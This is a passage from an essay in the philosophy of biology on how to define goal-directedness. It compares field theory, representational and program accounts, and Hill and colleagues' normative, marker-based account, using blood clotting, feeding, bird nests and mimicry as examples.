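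Babcock and McShea call their alternative field theory. A field, in their sense, is a physical structure that surrounds the entity it directs and can influence it anywhere inside. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads from a ship. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, it is still within the sound and can correct its course (persistence), and it can start from anywhere the sound reaches (plasticity). Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition. The field also removes any need for causation by the future, because it is already present wherever the torpedo wanders.

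The torpedo needs its electronics, of course. Babcock and McShea distinguish mechanism, which lies inside, from guidance, which comes from the field. Young sunflowers turn from east to west with the sun, but they stop doing so in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The parts of the plant that detect light and bend the stem are necessary, but they hold no information about where the sun is. (There is evidence that sunflowers have a daily rhythm of their own, so they may hold some information about the time.)

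"Outside" here means outside the thing being directed, which can be part of an organism. In a fruit fly embryo, cells secrete molecules that form gradients along the whole body, and these gradients guide its division into segments. The gradients are inside the embryo but outside each cell.

This is not quite a definition. In 2021 Babcock and McShea said they were offering only a regularity among goal-directed things, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and that nothing in the theory required every such thing to have a field. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* they went further and called fields necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, since most things inside the Milky Way, for instance, do not steer by it.

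A dung beetle with a ball of dung rolls it straight away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, the beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight line. The experiment shows that the beetle needs the sky to steer, but not that the sky gives the beetle its goal. Two beetles that leave a pile on opposite sides roll in opposite directions under the same stars, so the difference between their courses must come from something else, most likely something inside the beetles.

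Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They say there are probably two goal-directed systems here. The light directs the moving organism, and a field inside the organism directs the switch. The same answer might explain how each beetle came to have its course. But while the beetles are rolling, the stars are the same for both, so only an inner difference can explain why one goes north and the other south.

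Human intentions look like the worst case for the theory because they are plainly internal. Babcock and McShea propose that an intention is a field within which a person's thoughts move. Someone who means to buy bread thinks about her keys and then her car, then spends twenty minutes on the phone, but the intention keeps bringing her back to bread. This describes the experience well, but so far it has little support as a claim about the brain. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that neuroscientists know little about how intentions drive thought, and that in one common model, brain areas act on one another in a chain, with none enclosing the next.

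Critics may also say that almost anything can be a field. Babcock and McShea's examples include advertising campaigns and the summer mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which drive caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers of science accept. That is a fair defence of the word, but anyone asking what makes caribou goal-directed will still want to know why so few of the things mosquitoes surround behave as caribou do.

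### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the four accounts to six cases. Verdicts with an asterisk are inferences from the account. The others rest on what the account's proponents or critics have said about that case or that kind of case.

| Case | Woodfield: wanting, or a state like it | Mayr: evolved program, or purpose | Okasha: representation of the endpoint | Babcock and McShea: field |
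|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not in the core sense; doubtful in the broader one* | Yes, if its design counts as a program* | Only if its setting represents a temperature* | Yes, if the surrounding air is the field* |
| Marble in a bowl | No* | No, it only obeys physical law* | No* | Yes, minimally |
| Knee reflex | No* | Yes, according to Nagel | Probably not* | Probably not, since the tap is a local cause* |
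| Tadpole becoming a frog | No, if Nagel is right | Yes | Only if genes, or something else in the tadpole, represent the frog | Yes |
| Salmon whose stream is dry | Yes, if it wants to get there or is in a similar state* | Yes, the program still encodes arrival* | Yes, if it represents the stream* | Yes, while some field still leads it there* |
| Person writing an article | Yes | Yes, as purposive behaviour | Yes | Yes, with the intention as the field |

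The dry stream was a problem for definitions by behaviour. The three accounts that put the cause inside the salmon can handle it much more easily, because a want, a program or a representation can remain when the stream has gone. Field theory can handle the salmon only if the field doesn't depend on the stream. Babcock and McShea's closest example is the sea turtle, which uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. That field would still be there if the beach were gone. But if a salmon followed only the scent of its stream, it would have no field to follow once the stream dried up.

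Only field theory counts the marble as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, defend this by making goal-directedness a matter of degree, as Tugby does, but they measure it by the number of levels of things nested within fields and the number of such hierarchies that run side by side. The marble is a uniform object in a gravitational field, with no relevant levels inside it, while a dung beetle has many, including separate systems for steering, growth and repair. They say an old mechanical watch is not goal-directed because, unlike a watch that gets the time from a phone, it doesn't correct itself when it runs slow.

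### Would a shared cause make goal-directed processes a natural kind?

Mayr and Nagel both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few awkward cases, and they tested definitions against those processes. Okasha asks whether these processes have anything in common that science could discover. He doesn't think it will be found in their behaviour, because people drop their goals so readily.

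Goal-directed processes could form a natural kind if they shared an inner cause, just as diamond and graphite look nothing alike but are both carbon. Okasha says that if Mayr had been right that programs control these processes, they would have formed a natural kind despite their apparent variety. Since that claim is in doubt, he considers an inner representation of the endpoint the most promising candidate. He concludes that if there is no common inner cause, or if the one that exists picks out the "wrong" class of processes, then the things people have traditionally called goal-directed are not a natural kind, and people may be projecting goals onto many of them.

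Field theory challenges this reasoning because it offers a common cause outside the directed entity. McShea and Babcock describe it as an informed bet that all goal-directed systems will turn out to share a nested structure. The bet has some practical content, since it implies that a biologist who sees an animal finding its way should first look for something large around the animal. But knowing that a turtle uses magnetism doesn't help anyone find the molecules that guide a fly embryo, and a marble in a bowl has the same nested structure as the turtle and the embryo.

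Okasha's talk of a "wrong" class also needs care. Scientists often revise which things they count as members of a kind when they discover what makes something a member, as they did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. Suppose that representations guide the salmon and the writer but that nothing in a tadpole represents a frog. Representation-guided behaviour could still be a natural kind, though a smaller one than Mayr and Nagel had in mind. A biologist might then keep "goal-directed" for the salmon and the writer, and say only that the tadpole reliably develops into a frog.

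## What goes wrong when the description and the explanation are merged?

A biologist who reserves "goal-directed" for the salmon and the writer, because representations guide them, makes that explanation part of the word's meaning. Mayr did the same with programs, and Woodfield with wanting. Hill and colleagues object to defining goal-directedness by any cause. They argue that we can't judge an explanation until we know what it is supposed to explain, and that a philosopher who builds a cause into the definition may be settling a question that experimenters should decide.

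### Knowing what needs explaining

Hill and colleagues state the first argument briefly. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. To judge whether some cause explains goal-directedness, we need to be able to tell which processes are goal-directed.
2. If we define goal-directedness by that same cause, we can't tell which processes are goal-directed until we know which of them have the cause.
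3. So we have no separate class of goal-directed processes against which to judge the explanation.
4. So we should first say what goal-directedness is without mentioning its cause.

Hill and colleagues use the example of blood clotting, which earlier accounts of goal-directedness had left out. When something cuts an artery, platelets help form a clot, which prevents dangerous blood loss. Suppose someone claims that all goal-directed processes come from an inner representation of the endpoint, and a critic objects that nothing in a platelet represents anything. If representation is part of the definition of goal-directedness, the first person can answer that clotting was never goal-directed. They could answer any other counterexample the same way, so the claim could never turn out to be false.

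Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, objects to Mayr that if goal-directed processes are by definition those that a program controls, nobody can dispute that programs control them. A critic who tried would be talking about a different kind of process. Hennig also points out a practical problem: if biologists build an explanation into their description and the explanation fails, they have to redefine every word that depended on it. Separating the two would let them keep the description and look for a better explanation.

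Lee and McShea give a similar reason for describing first. They say their measures of persistence and plasticity make it possible to investigate what causes goal-directed behaviour. For example, a researcher could disable one of a bacterium's receptors and see whether its persistence falls.

The argument applies only to general claims. A biologist can discover how salmon find their home streams without any account of goal-directedness, because "salmon return to the stream where they hatched" is a sufficient description. Mayr's claim was about goal-directed processes in general, so to judge it we have to know which processes are goal-directed. Mayr and Nagel both worked from a list of agreed examples, which is useful up to a point, but we can't use such a list to decide a case like clotting, which nobody had put on it.

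People may still disagree about what is goal-directed even when they leave causes out. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test that mentions neither programs nor inner goals. We imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going for a while and reproduce. A bacterium or a honeybee colony could, so both are candidates for goal-directedness. A gene or a heart could not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger. Bourrat and Barron don't discuss clotting, but the clotting system would presumably fail too, so they would ascribe any goal-directedness to the whole animal, whereas Hill and colleagues ascribe it to the clotting system itself.

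The choice of examples can also favour one side. Hill and colleagues suggest that the clearest cases of biological agency may be systems that indisputably have no belief-like or desire-like states. Anyone who starts from blood clotting will find it harder to believe that an inner goal is essential than someone who starts from a person writing an article.

### How birds build nests and learn songs

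The second argument can also be set out in steps:

1. Experiments should decide what produces a behaviour, for example whether a bird builds by simple rules or by memory and learning.
2. Suppose that a philosopher's definition makes one of these mechanisms necessary for goal-directedness.
3. Anyone who accepts the definition, and who also takes nest building to be goal-directed, must then conclude that birds have that mechanism, whether or not anybody has done the experiments.
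4. So we should not define goal-directedness by a mechanism.

Breen, Guillette and Healy reviewed nearly 150 years of observations and experiments in *What Can Nest-Building Birds Teach Us?* and concluded that instinct alone can't account for how birds build nests. People have often thought they already knew the explanation. *From neurons to nests* recounts that Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, argued that inexperienced birds' first nests are comparable to those of experienced birds. The public and most scholars came to agree that birds build by instinct alone.

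*The role of cognition in nesting* (Lehtonen, Helanterä and colleagues, 2023) collects much of the evidence for learning. Young village weaverbirds build crude, loose nests, while older ones weave neat, compact nests, presumably because they have learned to weave. Zebra finches with building experience came to prefer stiffer string, which let them finish a nest with fewer pieces. Male zebra finches also changed their preference for a material depending on whether they had been using it when they lost their eggs. *When birds build nests, they're also building a culture*, from The Public's Radio, describes researchers' study of nearly 450 grass structures that white-browed sparrow weavers had built over two years in the Kalahari Desert. Neighbouring groups built very different-looking structures, and the researchers concluded that the birds learn building rules that pass from one generation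 of a family to the next.

But a bird can learn which string to use without any idea of the finished nest. Perhaps learning only adjusts a set of simple reactions. Walsh, Hansell and colleagues, in *Are elaborate bird nests built using simple rules?*, warn that complex behaviour isn't enough to confirm that an animal learns or remembers, since ants and termites may build complex structures by fairly simple processes. Lehtonen and colleagues mention birds that will retrieve objects near the nest that aren't eggs but are similar enough to them. They also describe honeybees that join separate sections of comb and build around obstacles. Experiments still need to determine whether the bees foresee the result or follow simpler rules.

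The evidence so far suggests that simple reactions and learning can both contribute to nesting, even in the same bird. If we defined goal-directedness by memory and learning, we might have to say that a finch's choice of string was goal-directed but its pushing the string into place was not, which would be a strange way to describe a bird building one nest.

Hill and colleagues' other example is birdsong. A young male zebra finch learns by imitating his father and practises his song thousands of times. Researchers found that neurons in the finch's brain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song. In some other species, a genetic program directs the song. If goal-directedness required a genetic program in the strict sense, the finch's singing would not qualify, and if it required learning, the singing of those other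 species would not.

But the two kinds of bird don't behave quite the same. A finch that never hears an adult male has nothing to imitate, while a bird with an innate song should still sing normally. So we can learn a good deal about the mechanism from a full description of what each bird would do in different circumstances, but much would remain unknown. We might know that a finch's song depends on what he hears without knowing anything about dopamine.

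The weak point of the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. A definition can't stop anyone from doing an experiment. Suppose we define goal-directedness by memory and learning, and experimenters then find that weavers follow simple rules. We could stop calling their nest building goal-directed, and biologists would know as much about weavers as before. We would have to reject the result only if we insisted on both keeping the definition and calling the building goal-directed. So the argument counts against deducing a mechanism from a word, but it doesn't show that no mechanism could belong in the definition.

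Mayr's "open" programs would let him avoid this mistake about song. But if everything a finch learns from his father counts as part of a program, it is hard to say what learned behaviour would not be program-guided, and Mayr's claim becomes much weaker.

### Four errors

The simplest error is to treat "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as equivalent, which requires no evidence. Quanta Magazine (2026) remarks that it isn't really controversial to say that living things are goal-directed, and that we can't watch a bird building a nest, or a white blood cell chasing a bacterium, without supposing that they are trying to accomplish something. Biologists can agree that the cell's movement is goal-directed because of what the cell does, such as turning when the bacterium turns. That agreement doesn't settle whether the cell is *trying* to do anything. The article also acknowledges that people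 disagree about what goal-directedness means.

Bourrat and Barron also switch between the two phrases, sometimes writing of a candidate for goal-directedness and sometimes of a candidate for having a goal. This doesn't harm their test, because they deliberately avoid the question of whether a bacterium represents anything. But a reader who took "having a goal" to mean having an inner state could conclude that a bacterium probably has such a state because it would survive being moved.

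A person can also keep the two phrases apart and then infer an inner goal from the pattern. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours, during which they lose sight of their prey. Okasha, relying on a 2011 book by Barrett, reports that they don't plan these routes, although they seem to scan the terrain carefully before setting off. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb that depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and in the right surroundings this takes it along the most direct route to its prey. The detours were some evidence of planning, but other evidence outweighed them. The spider could still have some other kind of inner goal, because the rule explains how it picks a path, and something in the spider might still keep it hunting while the prey is out of sight.

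The opposite error is to deny the pattern because no inner goal has been found. Okasha describes how the ethologist David McFarland argued that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed. McFarland seems to have thought this because he didn't believe in mental representations, which he could not see how to reconcile with neuroscience. If "goal-directed" means "caused by a representation of the goal", his conclusion follows. But someone who has lost her keys will still look in her coat, then in the car, then under the sofa, and stop when she finds them, and McFarland's argument doesn't show otherwise. Hill and colleagues similarly ask whether activities that reliably lead to a characteristic result would no longer be goal-directed if it turned out that nothing like a belief or a desire produced them. They think it would be a problem to say so.

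Finally, people cite goal-directedness to explain behaviour that it only summarises. Hennig finds a warning against this in the work of the psychologist Floyd Allport, who used the word "teleonomic" in 1937, two decades before Pittendrigh. Allport was criticising psychologists who explained behaviour by character traits. If a man shouts at a waiter and we say he did it because he is aggressive, we may only mean he often does such things. That helps us predict what he will do next time, but it doesn't tell us what made him shout. Likewise, if "goal-directed" just means that a bird tends to repair its nest, calling its behaviour goal-directed doesn't explain why it replaced a stick.

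Some redescriptions do explain, though. Hennig borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Thompson: a man is asked why he is pulling a cord, and he answers that he is starting an engine. His answer redescribes the action and also explains it, by presenting it as part of a larger one. Saying that a bird is building a nest explains in the same way why it is arranging sticks. Hennig calls the nest an *internal* end of the arranging, because arranging the sticks is already building the nest. Laying eggs is an *external* end, because the bird isn't yet laying eggs when it builds. An internal end can both describe and explain what the bird is doing, while an external end can only explain it. So description and explanation overlap, and we go wrong only when we treat a tendency as the cause of its own instances.

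Bourrat and Barron help to keep these matters apart by asking two questions. Is the system a candidate for goal-directedness? And is it useful to explain what the system does by a goal? The answers can combine in four ways, and each combination has examples in biology:

| | Explanation that cites a goal | Step-by-step explanation that cites no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for goal-directedness | A cheetah hunts in order to get food | How a plant's mechanisms respond to drought |
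| Not a candidate | Genes have the goal of making copies of themselves | An ordinary biochemical pathway |

A plant is still a candidate for goal-directedness after someone works out the chemistry of its response to drought, and a gene does not become a candidate just because biologists find it helpful to speak of its goal. Bourrat and Barron think such shorthand is often worth using. A full mechanical account of the heart would take a book, and sometimes it is enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood. But shorthand can also hide important facts. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her.

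### Sciences that define things by their causes

Scientists define some things by their causes or hidden structure, often with good results. Chemists define water by its composition, so steam is water, but a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else would not be. Doctors define many infectious diseases by the virus or bacterium that causes them. If defining goal-directedness by its cause is a mistake, we need to know why defining tuberculosis by a bacterium is not.

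The history of AIDS suggests that merging a description with an explanation can hide evidence about the cause. In 1982 American health officials defined the new disease by certain illnesses, mostly rare infections and cancers, in people who had no known reason for weakened immunity. Nobody knew the cause, and some researchers suspected inhaled drugs. If officials had written that suspicion into the definition, it would have excluded people with haemophilia who fell ill after treatment with blood products, even though these patients were an important clue that something in blood was spreading the disease. By 1985, researchers had found the virus and developed a test for it, and officials added the test to the definition. Patients who tested negative then generally no longer counted as having AIDS.

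Officials were right to leave the cause out of the definition in 1982 and to include it later. A definition by cause in 1982 would have had the faults that Hill and colleagues describe. Doctors would have had no independent group of patients on whom to test the drug theory, and the definition would have prejudged what their studies were supposed to find out. A few years later, doctors had studied the patients who met the 1982 definition and found what nearly all of them had in common.

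Discovering a mechanism can also lead scientists to divide up a phenomenon differently. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer remember new events. But when researchers asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from one day to the next, although he didn't remember having tried it before. Scientists now treat memory for events and memory for skills as different phenomena, partly because they depend on different parts of the brain. They would have missed this distinction if they had refused to revise their first description of memory.

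Someone who thinks that goal-directedness depends on an inner representation can therefore treat the idea as a hypothesis. We pick out the salmon, the writer, the tadpole and the other cases by what they do, then look for representations in them. If nearly all the clear cases have one, we can make it part of the definition and use it to decide the doubtful cases, such as the thermostat. If most of the clear cases don't have one, the hypothesis is false. We can treat Mayr's view in the same way, as the claim that programs control the processes we already call goal-directed. The claim would then not be true by definition, and experiments such as those on two-headed flatworms could count against it.

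### Does it matter that nobody can see a program?

Nagel objects to Mayr that nobody can observe a program. This objection would permanently rule out defining goal-directedness by inner causes, but it fails if Okasha is right that how we recognise goal-directed behaviour doesn't determine what makes it goal-directed.

Biologists can test for causes they can't see, for example by raising a bird where it hears no song. They can sometimes record what is going on inside the animal, as they did with the finches' dopamine neurons. This also weakens the complaint that nobody can see a program.

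Okasha's answer also applies to the second step of Hill and colleagues' first argument, which was that if we define goal-directedness by a cause, we can't tell which processes are goal-directed until we know which have the cause. That doesn't follow. People could tell water from wine without any chemistry, and we could likewise recognise most goal-directed behaviour by its persistence and plasticity, even if a representation made it goal-directed. We would sometimes be wrong, but we would have examples to test the claim about representations on.

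To recognise goal-directed processes by their persistence and plasticity, we still need to describe those features without mentioning representations, the cause we want to test. Hill and colleagues are right about this, but their argument does not show that this description must also be the definition of goal-directedness.

Part of Nagel's complaint also still holds. If a proposed definition overturned most of our judgements about clear cases, we would have reason to think it defined something else. So it counts against Mayr's definition that it seems to include the knee reflex, although one odd case isn't decisive. This argument assumes, as Nagel does, that our judgements are reliable. Okasha doubts that too, because people readily see purpose where there is none. If most of our judgements were mistaken, they would be a poor starting point for any definition, whether by behaviour or by cause.

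### A provisional description or a permanent one?

The first argument still gives researchers reason to describe the cases without the cause they mean to test, and then to revise the description if the results call for it. The second argument shows that we can't conclude from the word "goal-directed" that a bird learns, remembers or follows a genetic program. Neither argument shows that the definition must always exclude causes.

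Hill and colleagues may not need anything stronger. They write of defining goal-directedness by "putative explanations", and an explanation that has passed enough tests is no longer putative. They also say that the phenomenon needs to be characterised *prior* to proposing and examining mechanisms, which is a claim about order. But they want to characterise goal-directedness independently of any explanatory mechanism. If they mean that no later discovery could properly change the definition, they need a further argument.

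Goal-directedness may be like anaemia in having no single cause. Doctors define anaemia as a shortage of healthy red blood cells or of haemoglobin, the protein in them that carries oxygen. Blood loss, lack of iron and inherited conditions can all cause it. Doctors know a great deal about these causes, but they have not replaced the definition with any one of them, because none is common to all patients. Instead, they distinguish kinds of anaemia. Hennig points out that a real heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons, and criticises Mayr for seeming to assume that processes which are goal-directed for different reasons must be goal-directed in different ways.

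On current biological evidence, goal-directedness looks more like anaemia, which has many causes, than AIDS, which has one. The salmon and the tadpole seem to work in quite different ways, and nobody has shown that both have an inner representation. This is a good reason to keep causes out of the definition for now. The reason may prove permanent, but that depends on what biologists find, so philosophers can't guarantee it in advance.

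Even if biologists found a common cause and redefined "goal-directedness" by it, they would still need a word for the pattern where that cause was missing. After doctors defined AIDS by a virus, for example, they occasionally met patients with similar immune damage but no trace of the virus. The new definition didn't make those patients any less ill, and doctors gave their condition its own name.

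## What do Hill and his co-authors propose instead?

Hill and colleagues argue that the varied processes people might consider goal-directed, such as nest building, blood clotting and feeding, can all go wrong. A bird can build a nest too shallow for its eggs, and blood can clot where there is no wound. They call this shared feature normativity, and they need it to define goal-directedness without referring to what produces it. Doctors can leave causes out of the definition of anaemia in the same way, because all the patients have the same shortage in their blood.

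They judge actions by four standards:

- A reliable system acts in the same way time after time.
- An accurate action is the right one for the circumstances.
- A timely action comes neither too early nor too late.
- An effective action succeeds, given the food, danger or other things around.

Clotting can fall short of any of these. Blood may fail to clot in a cut artery, or it may clot in an uninjured one and block it. A clot may also start too late, stop growing too soon or grow too large.

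Persistence and plasticity don't capture this. A toad that follows a moving strip of card may be as persistent as one that follows a worm, and may find as many ways round a stone, but only the toad following the card is making a mistake. Hill and colleagues don't discuss the marble in a bowl, but their account would presumably exclude it, because nothing would count as the marble rolling too soon or to the wrong place.

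### Norms without intentions or duties

Hill and his co-authors call an action mistaken if it serves a living thing badly in its environment. They use the word "normative" without its usual suggestion of rules that people ought to follow, and they don't tie norms to intention, consciousness, language, free will, value judgements or obligation. A platelet can therefore make a mistake without trying to do anything or having a duty to clot. Philosophers disagree about whether norms belong to the natural world that science studies, and Hill and his co-authors mostly set that debate aside. They claim only that biologists can observe mistakes and test for them, as a pathologist does on finding a clot in an artery with no wound.

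On this view, an action is correct if it could be effective in the environment. By "action", Hill and his co-authors mean behaviour directed towards objects or events around the system, such as food, mates, shelter and predators. They concentrate on survival goals, such as getting enough nutrition, fighting infection and keeping the body at the right temperature. They accept that some behaviour, such as self-sacrifice, does not keep the individual alive, but their argument needs only the premise that survival goals exist, which is hard to deny.

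### Adding action and norms to Nagel's statement

Hill and colleagues build their account on a statement by Nagel about functions. Nagel had noticed that goal-directed behaviour can be mistaken and need correcting, but he didn't analyse what "mistaken" means. They call his statement G0, and in slightly different words it goes like this:

**G0.** Saying that an item *i* has the function *F* in a system *S* and an environment *E* presupposes that *S* is directed at some goal *G* and that *F* helps *S* reach or maintain *G*.

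In Nagel's example, *i* could be the kidneys, *F* passing more or less water, *S* the body and *G* blood that is 90 per cent water. "Function" here means what an item does for the system.

**G1** adds action, so that not just the system but an action it generates is directed at *G*. A biologist who uses G1 therefore has to say what the system does, what starts and stops the action, and what in the environment the action concerns.

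**G2** adds the norms in three places. The item's function is now to do *F* appropriately and on time, the system's action has to be accurate and effective, and the system has to be accurately directed at a relevant goal.

These statements work like a form for a biologist to fill in when describing a case, and G2 adds the ways each entry could go wrong. None of the statements defines goal-directedness in other terms, since they all use the word "directed".

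### How clotting starts

A cut in an artery exposes collagen, a large protein in the tissue beneath the artery's lining. Collagen contains repeats of three amino acids, glycine, proline and hydroxyproline (GPO). Platelets in the blood carry a receptor, glycoprotein VI (GPVI), that binds to these repeats. *Clustering of glycoprotein VI (GPVI) dimers upon adhesion to collagen* explains that this binding sets off a chain of signals inside the platelet, which activates it and leads to a clot.

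We can now fill in G2. In the clotting system, and in an environment with sharp objects, a function of the GPVI receptor is to start clotting appropriately and on time. This presupposes that the system forms a well-placed clot of the right size, and that forming it is directed at preventing life-threatening blood loss.

Hill and colleagues point out that this sequence includes no receptor for injuries. A short string of amino acids, the GPO triplet, activates the platelets. No two wounds are alike, so a system that had to recognise wounds would have to assess many complicated and varying objects before it could act. Even whole collagen would be a poor trigger, because the molecule has several thousand amino acids and each wound exposes a different portion of them. The GPO triplet is small and always the same, so a receptor can detect it quickly.

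The example has a medical weakness. Hill and colleagues describe GPVI as one of the receptors necessary for this sequence, and they test a function by seeing what happens without the item. According to *Molecular Proteomics and Signalling of Human Platelets in Health and Disease*, people who lack GPVI bleed to varying degrees but mostly not severely, which suggests that GPVI matters more for harmful clots in arteries than for stopping ordinary bleeding. So GPVI probably contributes less to preventing fatal blood loss than a reader would expect from G2 filled in this way. This doesn't weaken the more general point, because the body's other ways of starting a clot also depend on particular molecules that a wound exposes or releases, not on the wound as such.

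### What a marker is

Hill and colleagues call the GPO triplet a marker for the injury. A marker is a physical entity that indicates an object or event that requires action, or might require it. Their formal definition has four clauses. Something *x* is a marker for *y*, for an organism *O* with respect to a goal *G* in an environment *E*, if:

1. *O*'s behaviour towards *y* is directed at *G*;
2. *x* is not the same thing as *y*;
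3. either *x* is a feature of *y*, or *x* is wholly distinct from *y* but systematically goes with it;
4. *O* could use *x* to achieve *G*.

A feature can be a part of the object, a property of it, or the way it looks, sounds or smells to the organism. The red of a ripe berry is a feature of the berry, but a bell that always rings before dinner is wholly distinct from the dinner. "Organism" here also covers colonies, populations, and parts of organisms such as a single platelet.

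A marker is not a representation in the sense of an inner state that stands for something. The GPO triplet is a piece of collagen, and it would still be there if no platelet ever came near it. The definition also doesn't require the organism to represent anything. Its first clause does mention goal-directed behaviour, so it defines markers and not goal-directedness.

### Why a meal ends before the food arrives

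Markers also help to end actions. Hill and colleagues describe the goal of eating as supplying the organs with the right amounts of glucose, fats, amino acids and other nutrients. Digesting food, absorbing its nutrients through the gut wall and carrying them in the blood to the tissues commonly takes several hours. An animal that kept eating until its organs had what they needed would grossly overfeed, taking in more than its tissues could process.

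So the brain has to rely on something that comes sooner. In mammals, food stretches the stomach and small intestine, and nerves signal this to the brain. Several hormones also help end the meal. A stretched stomach is a marker for nutrition that has not yet reached the tissues. It can mislead, since a large drink of water also stretches the stomach, while a handful of nuts hardly does.

Hill and his co-authors note that feeding looks like a textbook case of the negative feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, except that the signal that ends a meal comes from the stomach, hours before the goal is reached. Rosenblueth and his co-authors required signals from the goal itself. Hill and his co-authors don't require feedback in every case. They think it unlikely that clotting stops because of feedback about whether the bleeding has stopped, though nobody has ruled out such feedback.

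Finding food poses a further problem. An animal can't safely learn that something is poisonous by eating it, so it has to judge by smell, colour or shape beforehand. The three cases fit the same form:

| | Clotting | Ending a meal | Approaching food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | GPVI receptor on platelets | Nerve signals from the gut | Smell receptors |
| What the item does | Starts clotting | Stops feeding | Identifies and locates food |
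| Goal | Preventing fatal blood loss | Right level of nutrition for the organs | Adequate nutrition |
| What requires the action | An injury | Enough food already eaten | Food nearby |
| Marker | GPO triplets | Stretched stomach | Smell |
| Possible mistake | A clot with no injury | Stopping after a large drink of water | Approaching something harmful that smells like food |

### Why physical difference doesn't settle correctness

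Hill and colleagues think that markers are arbitrary in an important way. A marker has some particular physical structure, but a different structure would do just as well if it led to equally reliable, accurate and timely action. They illustrate this with four possible markers for injury:

- M1 is the actual marker, the repeated GPO triplet.
- M2 has a different structure but starts clotting equally well, so a response to it is equally correct.
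- M3 makes clotting less reliable, less accurate or late, so a response to it is a mistake.
- M4 starts clotting faster than M1 and so gives better protection against blood loss.

We can't sort M2, M3 and M4 into equally good, worse and better by measuring how far each differs physically from M1, because M2 might differ greatly from M1 without affecting the animal's survival, while even a slight difference between M3 and M1 could be fatal.

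Part of this has been tested. The experiments in *Role of Platelet Glycoprotein VI and Tyrosine Kinase Syk in Thrombus Formation* compared synthetic collagen fragments containing GPO with fragments that had glycine, proline and a second proline instead. The change is small, since hydroxyproline is proline with one extra oxygen atom. But the GPO fragments, unlike the others, activated platelets strongly through GPVI and quickly built up clots. If a person's collagen had the second proline in place of hydroxyproline, injuries would presumably trigger clotting less reliably, as with M3.

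*Beyond antiplatelets* reports that convulxin, a molecule from snake venom, activates platelets in much the same way as collagen. In that respect it resembles an M2, but it is not an equally good marker, because convulxin in the blood does not indicate a wound that a clot could seal. A molecule's chemistry and that of the platelets determine whether it activates them, but whether it is a good marker also depends on what it occurs with in the environment.

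Correctness can change with the environment too. If conditions made people more prone to clots that block arteries, the sluggish response to M3 might save lives and the response to M1 might no longer be correct. A mutation that produced M3 could then spread by natural selection.

This argument shows only that a physical description of the markers alone leaves out which is better. Someone who also described the wound, the bleeding and whether the animal survived would have all the facts needed to tell M3 from M2. Hill and colleagues claim only that the differences in structure are not enough, and the GPO experiments fit that claim well.

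### Two kinds of mistake

An organism can respond to a good marker in the wrong situation. GPO triplets are a good marker for injury, but they also occur on atheromatous plaques, the fatty deposits that build up in artery walls. If platelets respond to the triplets on a plaque when there is no injury, they form a clot that may block the artery. Hill and colleagues call this a mistake of misidentification.

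An organism can also respond to a poor marker in the right situation. Suppose a person with M3 instead of M1 cuts an artery. Clotting is the right response, but M3 indicates the injury badly, so the clot comes late. Treating the plaque would not help this person.

The idea of misidentification helps with an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made to Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infections. Matthen and Levy argued that Nagel would have to say that destroying the body was the goal. Hill and his co-authors reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The immune system recognises these agents by molecules on their surfaces, and its attack is misdirected when it can't distinguish those molecules from ones on the body's own cells. To call the attack misdirected, Hill and his co-authors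 need a standard that doesn't simply follow what the immune system happens to do. They use effective action in the environment, because destroying an infection helps the animal and destroying its joints does not.

### Mimicry

Some organisms benefit from the mistakes of others. The chicks of some birds that lay in other species' nests make calls like those of the host's own young, and the host feeds them. Some flowers look like wounded insects and so attract the flies that pollinate them. The Venus flytrap attracts insects by smelling like food. Some infectious agents carry molecules similar to those of the body they invade, and the immune system does not attack them.

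Hill and colleagues argue that none of this would be possible if organisms responded to the objects themselves. If a fly could respond only to actual food, no flower could attract it by imitating food. Because the fly responds to a smell or pattern, anything with the same smell or pattern can attract it. The same reasoning applies to misidentification.

There is experimental evidence from toads. The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed them dummy objects, with no prey or predators present, and found that the toads approached rectangles moving in the direction of their longer side. A worm moves like that, but a strip of card can be made to do the same. The philosopher Karen Neander, who discussed these experiments in 2017, pointed out that some worm-like things are not worms and some worms don't look worm-like to a toad.

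Neander was interested in what the toad's brain represents, and philosophers have long asked a similar question about frogs. When a frog snaps at a small dark speck, does its brain represent a speck or a fly? Hill and colleagues say that the speck is the marker, and that its link to flies depends on whether responding to it is a basis for effective action. It is in a pond full of flies, but not in a laboratory where someone flicks pellets past the frog.

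### Markers that animals learn

Natural selection takes generations to establish a marker, so a toad whose prey suddenly changed shape would need a quicker way to adjust. Many animals can adjust more quickly by learning new markers during their lives. Hill and colleagues think this works because markers are arbitrary. If almost any structure can serve as a marker, then almost any sight, sound or smell that reliably comes before food can become a marker for it.

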